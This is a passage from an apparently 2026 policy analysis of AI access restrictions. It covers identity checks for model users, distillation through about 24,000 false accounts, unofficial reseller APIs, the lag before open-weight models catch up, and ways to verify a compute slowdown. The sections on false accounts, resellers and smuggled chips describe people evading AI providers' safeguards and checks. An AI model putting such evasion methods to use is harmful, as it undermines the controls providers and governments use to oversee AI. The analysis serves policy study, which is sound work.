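A court might have answered some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its development team includes Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

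Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said that every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for a client, but the outcome supports her claim. No judge ruled on whether a query is an export, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing or appeal.

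The power works even if it would fail in court, because a company that receives such a letter must obey it or risk criminal penalties, and a lawsuit takes longer than most companies can wait. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process.

### What an identity check proves

With six months' notice, Anthropic could have asked its users for evidence of their nationality, but most of the evidence online companies collect has little to do with it.

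| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Somebody can read messages sent there | Name, country and almost everything else |
| Payment card | A card company has accepted somebody and will pay | Whether the cardholder is the user |
| Company record | A company exists, with an address and named directors | Who ultimately owns it, and who uses the account |
| Identity document and matching selfie | The applicant is probably the person on the document | Who sends the requests later, and for whom |

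Of these, only an identity document could show nationality, and not every document does. A driving licence usually shows where somebody lives. A passport shows one citizenship, but its holder may have another.

Even a perfect identity check identifies only the person who opens the account. Ana has no account with the model provider, but the company behind her travel app does. The provider may have seen one company director's passport, but the requests come from Ana and thousands of other people whose names it never learns. To obey the June order selectively, the provider would have had to make every such company check every user, and Ana would have had to upload a passport before asking about the 09.32 to Edinburgh. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when twenty people in an office share one login.

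When a reseller buys access in its own name and sells it on, the provider cannot tell who is using its models, because it sees only one customer making many requests. The provider can contractually require legitimate resellers, such as the large cloud companies, to check their own customers. But an unofficial reseller has a strong incentive to withhold any information that would get its account closed.

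### OpenAI's documents and Anthropic's ownership rule

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that use its API, giving those that pass access to more advanced models and features. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), someone must present a government identity document from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

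Under that last condition, somebody who wanted 20,000 verified organisations within three months would need documents from 20,000 different people. The check makes large numbers of false accounts expensive, though it does not rule them out.

Some honest applicants fail verification too. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists common reasons for refusal, including a blurry or damaged document, a photograph that does not match the selfie, and a digital copy in place of the original. OpenAI also asks some individual users for identification. It makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, so anyone who lacks an acceptable document or won't provide one loses access.

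Anthropic's terms already barred use from certain places, including China, but companies based there kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explained that the company found this dangerous because the law in such countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the new terms exclude any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions.

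A company register can often show who owns more than half of a business, so this rule is easier to apply than a nationality test. Indirect ownership is harder to assess. Suppose a Beijing company owns 70 per cent of a holding company in Dublin, which owns 60 per cent of a start-up in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company 42 per cent of the start-up, which is below the threshold. But the Beijing company controls the Dublin company, which controls the start-up, so a provider that traces control through the chain would refuse the start-up access. An ownership rule also fails to cover an investor who holds 30 per cent but has a great deal of influence, and it excludes a Chinese-owned firm in London that only wants help with its invoices.

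### False accounts

Anthropic published the most detailed figures on evasion five months after it announced the ownership rule. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 false accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation into their own models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

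If 16 million exchanges were spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account would have had fewer than 700. A programmer using an agent heavily could reach that number in days, so each account could have looked normal on its own.

The figures show that whatever checks Anthropic made at sign-up failed thousands of times, but that it could later work out who many of the users were. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to senior staff, and detected MiniMax's activity before that company had released the model it was training. Anthropic identified the developers from the pattern of requests across many accounts, which an identity check does not reveal.

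These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and the company uses them to argue for export controls it has long supported. OpenAI has made similar accusations, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The larger uncertainty is about campaigns that nobody noticed, because counts of closed accounts don't include them.

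### Unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the buyers' side of the trade in what they call shadow APIs. These unofficial services sell access to well-known models in places where the developers do not, without disclosing where the access comes from. Among 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, the researchers identified 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. Tracing these services through other public code led them to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals.

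For these users, a regional ban has left providers knowing less about who uses their models. They are academics who publish their code, and most work at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Providers would know these users' names and universities if they served them directly. Instead, the restrictions have sent them to sellers about whom little is known. Individuals who do not properly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

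Buyers often got something other than the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections from three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent correctly through Google and about 37 per cent through the shadow services. Fingerprinting gives probabilities, so a failed test does not prove that a seller swapped the model. The other 14 services may also be better or worse. Still, some people who think they have evaded a restriction seem to be paying for a weaker model. That is bad for medical research, but it also means that the services' customer numbers overstate how much restricted capability they provide.

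### The case against checking everyone

In November 2026 the Cato Institute published a case against broad identity checks for AI. It starts from American banking, where the law makes banks report every cash transaction above $10,000 along with the customer's identity. Cato cites a year in which the system cost $59 billion to comply with and produced 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one for every 100,000 reports. This ratio exaggerates the waste, since other agencies also use the reports and some reports help in cases that began elsewhere. But Congress has complained that the volume of reports gets in the way of law enforcement.

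Cato expects AI companies to do worse than banks, because "cyber-related activity" is much vaguer than $10,000 in cash. A company that faces penalties for missing a dangerous customer would report every borderline one. Cash depositors learned to split their money into smaller sums, and AI users could more easily divide their work among accounts and providers or run an open-weight model at home. Cato thinks such a system would mostly separate candid users from less candid ones.

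The privacy argument is that a log of one customer's security questions may reveal which of its systems have unrepaired flaws. If a provider keeps such logs for thousands of identified customers, an attacker could learn about the flaws of many of them in a single break-in. The argument about speech is that some researchers and journalists, who routinely ask how attacks work, will stop asking or turn to foreign and open-weight models if they think officials may read these logs and see their names.

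Cato illustrates how hard it is to tell customers apart by imagining two people who type the same request to map a network. One is testing a rural hospital's defences and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. A provider cannot distinguish them without more information about the users. This example supports identity checks as much as it undermines them, because the provider has to refuse both, help both or find out who they are. A gang can lie on a form, but it has more trouble getting a hospital to confirm the job.

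### Checking fewer people more carefully

Cato accepts identity checks in one setting, where a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. Many supporters of tiered access would likewise ask for proof of identity only from people who want the safeguards lifted.

Identity checks are more practical when a provider requires them only for users who want riskier capabilities. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 20,000 of whom want unrestricted help with security work, and its identity check wrongly rejects one honest person in a hundred. Checking everyone would turn away about a million people. Checking only the 20,000 would turn away about 200, few enough for staff to hear their appeals. If properly investigating each user takes an hour, ten full-time employees could investigate the 20,000 in a year, while investigating all 100 million would take 50,000 employees.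 A stolen database would also expose 20,000 sets of documents instead of 100 million.

The case of the South Korean company shows that even a short list of users can be wrong. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about one firm among roughly 160 organisations. But once they had identified it, Anthropic could withdraw its access without affecting anyone else's, which was impossible with Fable's millions of anonymous users.

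Narrow checks do little against distillation. The false accounts that Anthropic described mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, which ordinary customers use every day and no sensible rule would reserve for customers who have proved their identity. A provider that wants to stop copying without identifying everyone has to study its traffic for suspicious patterns, which requires the records that worry Cato. A provider will not catch much unless customers give up some anonymity when they sign up or some privacy afterwards.

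Nationality is a poor basis for either kind of check. Kishore Khandavalli, who runs two software companies, points out in TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* that many of the engineers building American AI are foreign nationals working there legally. Sudden bans also make customers abroad reconsider their suppliers. After the June order, the European Commission said that Europe needed technological sovereignty. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, which sells a competing product, called the order "a massive wake-up call" in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Customers who lost Fable overnight may agree with him.

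### What would settle the matter

Settling the legal question will take a statute or a judgment. If the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, BIS would clearly have power over remote access to controlled items, and the remaining dispute would be whether a model is one of them. Otherwise, the question will probably stay unsettled until another order lasts long enough for a court to rule on it.

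Providers could measure whether their identity checks work. With the provider's consent, an auditor could submit a few hundred applications, some genuine and some false, without telling staff which were which. The share of false applications that succeed and the share of genuine ones that fail would be a far better measure than the number of accounts closed. American developers have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December, so someone will soon be able to run such a test.

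Providers could also publish what information each closed account was opened with and how long the account lasted. In February, Anthropic reported 24,000 false accounts but not how many had passed a document check. Stricter checks would be worth trying if nearly all of them had been opened with only an email address and a payment card, but asking honest customers for more documents would achieve little if thousands had been opened with convincing ones.

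Researchers could check whether regional bans work by repeating Zhang and colleagues' tests every few months and recording the prices. Effective bans should make genuine access to the strongest models scarcer and more expensive on the unofficial market. If buyers in restricted countries can still get the real model at a discount, the bans are mainly stopping people who choose to comply.

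## How long restrictions last before open-weight models catch up

An identity check can keep someone from using a hosted model, but it achieves little once an equally capable model is free to download. Most people on both sides of the debate accept that this will happen eventually. They disagree about how many months it will take and whether defenders can fix enough weaknesses in that time.

Suppose a developer restricts a new model that is good at hacking to organisations that maintain important software, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. Supporters of restricted access say those six months give defenders a head start. Critics answer that a small hospital may need longer than that to install any fixes, and that honest users go without the model in the meantime.

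### Two ways to measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

One way to measure the lag is to count the days since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Another is to divide the gap in points by the number of points the best models gain in a year. Epoch AI estimates that they have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

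The highest open-weight score in Epoch's figures, which run to mid-August 2026, is 157.33. It belongs to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July. The first closed model to score at least as much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March, 133 days earlier. The best closed model in July was Claude Fable 5, with 162.48:

(162.48 − 157.33) ÷ 14 = 0.37 years, or 4.4 months

Since 133 days is also 4.4 months, the two methods agreed in July. By November they no longer did. Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*:

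(174 − 157.33) ÷ 14 = 1.19 years, or 14.3 months

| Date | Best closed score | K3's gap in points | Time since a closed model first reached K3's score | Gap divided by 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | 162.48 | 5.15 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 9 November 2026 | 174 | 16.67 | 8.2 months | 14.3 months |

The two methods give different results in November because closed models had begun to improve faster than 14 points a year. They scored about six points above Epoch's trend line, which was at about 168 for that month. Those six points add five months to the lag calculated by dividing the gap by 14 points a year, but they don't change the lag counted in days. Counting days shows how long ago closed models reached K3's level. Dividing the gap gives a rough forecast of how long a developer at K3's level would need to reach Fable 5.2 if it gained 14 points a year. The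 forecast is more useful to a government deciding whether to restrict Fable 5.2, but it is only as reliable as the assumed rate of improvement. Both November figures also exaggerate how far behind open-weight models are today, because Moonshot has replaced K3 with a much stronger model since August.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70, so if the closed models' scores are right, K3's lag in July could have been from 84 to 217 days.

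### Current estimates

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days using a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
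|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so quoting the figure from a release day can make the gap look small. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed.

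Raschka's figures also cover Fable 5, which the US government took off the market in June. Fable 5 scored 323 and K3.1 Pro scored 337, so by 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's launch, anyone could download a model of at least the same general ability. The restrictions on Fable 5 had ended four months earlier.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. He therefore doesn't measure the lag from the April release of Claude Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners, so the lag he reports is shorter than the head start those partners had.

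Epoch AI's most recent general estimate, from May, was that the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 points, behind on average since January 2026. (At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so the two methods disagreed then as well.) In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated about three months. It warns that the true gap may be larger, because there is some evidence that open-weight developers train more aggressively for the tests. Dario Amodei estimates that American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which is longer than any of these averages.

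### Why the lag depends on the task

K3 was ahead of every closed model at some tasks and far behind at others. The Decoder reported that people who compared websites built by different models preferred K3's to those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest level of a test of expert mathematics, K3 got about 39 per cent right, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic got close to 90. Moonshot's own choice of tests favoured K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of those 35 tests.

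A developer with limited computing power has good reason to use it on skills customers will pay for, and many more customers want a model to build websites than to write mathematical proofs. Distillation may also transfer some skills more easily than others.

Hacking is one of the tasks where open-weight models have been further behind. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models step 28.5, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for this work in June, reached step 11. In August, the British institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry's *Open-weight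 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best of them.

That October estimate is probably out of date. K3.1 Pro came out three weeks later and beat GLM-5.3 on all three security tests in a table published by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). On one of them, ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, compared with 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

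### The cost of running a large model

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at two bytes each the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to half a byte reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, which is still far more than a home computer can hold in memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the compressed weights would take at least 18 of them. That is slightly more than the 16 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow outside monitored buildings.

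A university or a criminal gang could rent that much hardware, but most people will use K3.1 Pro through a company that hosts it. Moonshot charges $2 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 for a million of output, a fifth of the price of Fable 5.1, according to Inc. Russia. Hosting companies can refuse customers and screen requests, as the developer of a closed model can, so publishing the weights doesn't immediately remove every point of control. But any company with the hardware can host the model, so a customer refused by one can try another.

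The hardware needed for a given level of performance also shrinks over time, because developers learn to get the same performance from smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI models within a year. If that still holds, an ability that first appears in a closed model reaches organisations with a rack of chips after roughly two to seven months and hobbyists within a year.

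### Whether months are enough

A restriction meant to prevent a particular harm stops working once an open-weight model can cause that harm, even if closed models are much better by then. GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind closed models on cyber skills, but Epoch found that it could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It succeeded against six versions, which cost roughly $1,000 each.

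This weakens the case for a short head start. Mozilla is among the best-prepared defenders, and it had used successive Claude models to find bugs in Firefox. But after a bug is found and fixed, the update still has to reach users' machines. Until it does, attackers can use the published fix to locate the bug.

Much depends on how quickly organisations repair their machines. Suppose, for illustration, that well-run organisations fix half of their machines still at risk every two months, and badly run ones do so every six months.

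| Organisations | Still at risk after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 35% | 13% | 2% |
| Badly run | 71% | 50% | 25% |

Extending a restriction from three months to six protects about another fifth of the machines in each group. By then, the well-run organisations have nearly finished the work. At the others, half the machines are still exposed when the open-weight model arrives, and a water company whose old control system no longer receives updates gains nothing from any delay. Restrictions therefore do the most good if somebody uses the time to help the slowest defenders, who are rarely among the early partners.

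If open-weight models take six to seven months to catch up, as Epoch estimated in October, the partners who received Mythos Preview in April had until October or November before those models matched its hacking ability. That was probably long enough to fix a great deal of widely used software, but it was too short to replace ageing equipment and would probably be too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

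The same uncertainty affects the argument over slowing AI down, since the American lead limits how long American companies can wait. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes being told in Washington that the United States needs to be further ahead of China before it can slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because Chinese models consistently test months behind, yet people treat any Chinese strength, from electricity to the number of engineers, as a reason to wait for a larger lead. Without a stated target, nobody can show that the policy has met it. People who want restrictions in order to gain time could avoid this problem by saying what the time is for and how long the work should take.

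### Moonshot's two releases

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, while the US administration was deciding which companies could use the newest American models, and soon published the full weights. In the joint British and American test, K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. While American officials were vetting customers for models with safeguards, anyone could freely download a somewhat weaker model that lacked effective ones.

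K3 doesn't clearly support either side, though. Inc. Russia reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and training K3 on an Anthropic model's answers. If the accusation is true, K3 caught up partly because Moonshot got around existing restrictions, and better enforcement would lengthen the lag. Critics can reply that developers will always find ways around restrictions, so the lag under imperfect enforcement is the one that matters.

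Moonshot itself tried to limit the danger from K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. The extra training made it far better at finding software flaws. Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in the training data and to security practice tasks, so it removed both from the version it meant to publish. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

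Moonshot measured the effect on a test that uses recently discovered flaws in Linux and other common software. According to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the problems, while the new model solved 90.5 per cent with the security material and 81.0 per cent without it. Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate but preserved more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. It also put the model behind a Chinese rival, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent.

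Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

### Removing knowledge before release

The best-known evidence for this kind of precaution comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training text of some models, using a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to judge the flagged ones. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

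Teaching a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the knowledge in its weights, where further training can recover it. If developers instead filter documents containing that knowledge out of the training data, the model has none to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after the main training.

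The researchers also found that filtering has a serious limit, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Anyone running an open-weight model can attach such a tool, so filtering protects best against information that is hard to find. The researchers' models were also about 400 times smaller than K3.1 Pro, and a larger model may work out more of what it has not read.

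Hacking is harder to filter out than biology. A model can't easily deduce the details of a pathogen from the rest of science, but a model that understands programs well enough to repair them can often see how they break. Moonshot kept general coding skills because customers want them. It also started from K3, which had presumably already learned a lot about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Both differences may help explain why Moonshot's filter achieved so little.

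The filter is also a commercial choice that Moonshot can reverse. According to kv.by, the company intends to gradually increase what its open models can do. That fits its stated aim, because an ability no longer extends the frontier once closed models have moved past it. Moonshot could therefore release models with hacking skills later without abandoning that aim.

### China's draft export controls

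The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more influence over the next release than the US government does. On 16 October, a week before Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and would restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, The Indian Express reports.

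According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft AI export rules cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would give open-source exports a simplified licence.

Under these terms, a company in Brazil could keep sending questions to a restricted model in Beijing, but the model's Chinese developer would need a licence to install it in São Paulo. American officials took nearly the opposite view in June, when they treated foreigners' use of a model hosted in the United States as requiring a licence. The Chinese approach is easier to enforce because a developer knows when it installs a model abroad but often doesn't know who is using one remotely.

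A strict version of the draft could push Chinese developers towards hosting their models instead of publishing them, which would lengthen the lag for everyone else. The simplified licence suggests that the Chinese government does not want this, and Chinese companies have gained many foreign customers through open releases. The chief executive of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, says the company halved its AI costs by moving to Kimi and GLM.

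Exporters already have to register some AI technologies while the draft is under discussion. Inc. Russia reports that the requirement covers open-weight models but not weights published earlier, such as K3's, and that it is unclear whether it applied to K3.1 Pro's weights. Those weights were published on schedule, so registration, if it was required, did not prevent their release.

### Whether governments could stop the next release

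A government can probably stop a company in its territory from publishing a model, though American developers would likely challenge a ban as a restriction on speech. The harder problem is that one country's ban does little while others keep publishing. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, and China's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If only the United States had banned open releases, the best downloadable model would have been the same. If only China had banned them, the best would have been Ergo or an older Chinese model, and the lag would have been up to 84 days longer. Only a ban in both countries would make the lag keep growing.

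The US government could instead discourage Americans from using Chinese models, and Congress is already looking into their use at Airbnb and at Cursor, which makes programming software. That might protect American developers from cheap competition, but it would not deter attackers, who have no reason to comply.

None of these measures would affect copies that people already have. Publishing weights lets others copy the files, and the copies work without any further contact with the developer. If Hugging Face deleted the page where Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, everyone who had downloaded the files would still have them and could pass them on, which Moonshot's licence expressly allows. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains that the licence does set some conditions. For example, a business that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million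 a year needs a separate agreement. Such terms bind companies that Moonshot can find and sue, but they don't cover recovering a copy.

Moonshot cannot withdraw K3.1 Pro or fix its safeguards for every user, as Anthropic can with Fable 5. If someone discovers next year that the model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous ability will keep the old one and can improve it with better tools or further training.

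A developer can postpone publishing a model's weights but can't withdraw them afterwards, so it has reason to test for longer before publishing weights than before launching a hosted model. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and could still have withdrawn the model during that time. Governments that don't want to ban open releases could ask for a longer interval, during which outside testers would use the hosted version. The developer would then publish the weights only if the results were acceptable. Legitimate users would wait a few more weeks for their own copy, but could use the hosted model in the meantime.

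## Whether a slow-down can be checked and enforced

A slow-down policy is meant to make each new generation of models arrive later than it otherwise would, whereas delaying the release of a model's weights gains time only once. Supporters of a slow-down need a way to confirm that developers are keeping to the limit, because a company or country that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. Under a cap on computing power, an inspector has to check the number of chips and the size of training runs. Under a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, an inspector has to check the work that a company's models do from day to day, which is much harder to observe from outside.

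### Finding the chips

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four US federal criminal cases over diverted advanced chips, filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty, and traced about $974 million of restricted hardware to buyers in China. In each case, a front company bought the hardware legally from an American supplier, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the shipment on to China.

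In the oldest case, prosecutors say a front company called Janford Realtor shipped at least 50 Nvidia H200 chips and several batches of H100s (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). An Nvidia spokesman replied that data centres are too complex to smuggle easily and that the company does not support or repair restricted products.

That reassurance applies better to Janford's few hundred chips than to the case against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the three had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million worth of which went to China. The FBI says the defendants set up fake equipment to pass audits. Super Micro, which prosecutors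 have not charged, says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

If the FBI is right, an inspector learns little by counting the machines in a data centre. The inspector would also have to read serial numbers and have the machines run a calculation that only the real chips could finish in time.

Estimates of the total are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At an assumed $35,000 for each chip and its share of a server, the $974 million in the four cases would buy about 28,000 chips, a fifth of the median estimate for 2024 alone. Prosecutors may therefore have found only a small part of the trade, but if the lowest estimate is right, they have found a large part.

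Even 28,000 chips matter. If they were all H100s in one data centre, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half months. (Some were older and slower, and they did not all go to one place.)

A company that rents chips abroad does not need to smuggle them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) connects the November rule on rented chips with worries about such arrangements, and mentions reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips involving a company called Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have gone to China. The reported deals were worth about twelve times as much as the hardware in all four criminal cases, so even a small share of them would add a lot to that total.

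### Location checks and registers

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes how a chip could help to prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a private key stored on the chip, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

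The check fails if somebody extracts the private key and uses it to answer from another machine. It also cannot find a chip that its owner has disconnected, although a chip that stops replying gives inspectors a reason to visit.

A location check doesn't help with rented computing power, because a company in Shanghai can rent a chip that is in Malaysia. Regulators have to rely on the data centre's customer records instead, and these may not show the final user. WilmerHale notes that the November rule can apply even when the data centre's own customer is acceptable, if that customer trains or supplies models for a restricted company. To comply, the data centre has to learn about its customers' customers, a problem model providers also have with resellers.

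A chip register would list each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale. Nvidia told TechSpot that it already tracks transactions in its chips, including second-hand sales. If its records are that complete, a register would be fairly cheap to start. But it would miss chips that disappeared before it began, and it would cover Chinese-made chips only if China took part.

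### Checking a training run

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips have done. The usual estimate for the training of a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Chinchilla, a model that Google DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to supervise a run of that size. But the formula is only as reliable as the developer's figures. Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check them in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

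In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector can retrieve later. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model from different stages. An inspector then picks chips at random and asks the developer to show which run produced each snapshot. The inspector tests the answer by repeating a short part of that run to see whether it turns one saved copy of the model into the next. A developer that trained a larger model than it declared would have snapshots it could not explain. The scheme is meant to work without exposing the developer's weights or data, and it does not cover consumer devices.

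Random selection keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and a developer secretly uses 757 of them for a forbidden run. The chance that an inspector who checks n chips finds at least one of the 757 is

1 − (1 − 0.00757)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the forbidden run, the inspector has to check about 395 chips. If the run used 10,000 chips, checking about 29 would be enough. But if the developer used chips that are not on the register, the chance is zero however many the inspector checks, so Shavit's scheme also monitors the supply chain.

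Much of the technology for checking a slow-down is unfinished. Chips would need logging software that their owners cannot switch off or alter. Repeating part of a training run on other machines rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so an inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept. Someone could exploit that margin to cheat. Researchers also need to make it harder to forge a convincing record.

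Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They identify six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. They think states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

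Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near future because greater access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre, read its records and question its engineers need tamper-proof chips less. This argument is strong for checks inside one country, where the government can order a company to give inspectors access, but weaker for checks between rival countries, since each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

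| What an inspector has to confirm | Methods available now | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres are where their owners say | Satellite images, electricity records, visits | Little |
| The declared chips are inside | Serial numbers, test calculations | Location checks that resist tampering |
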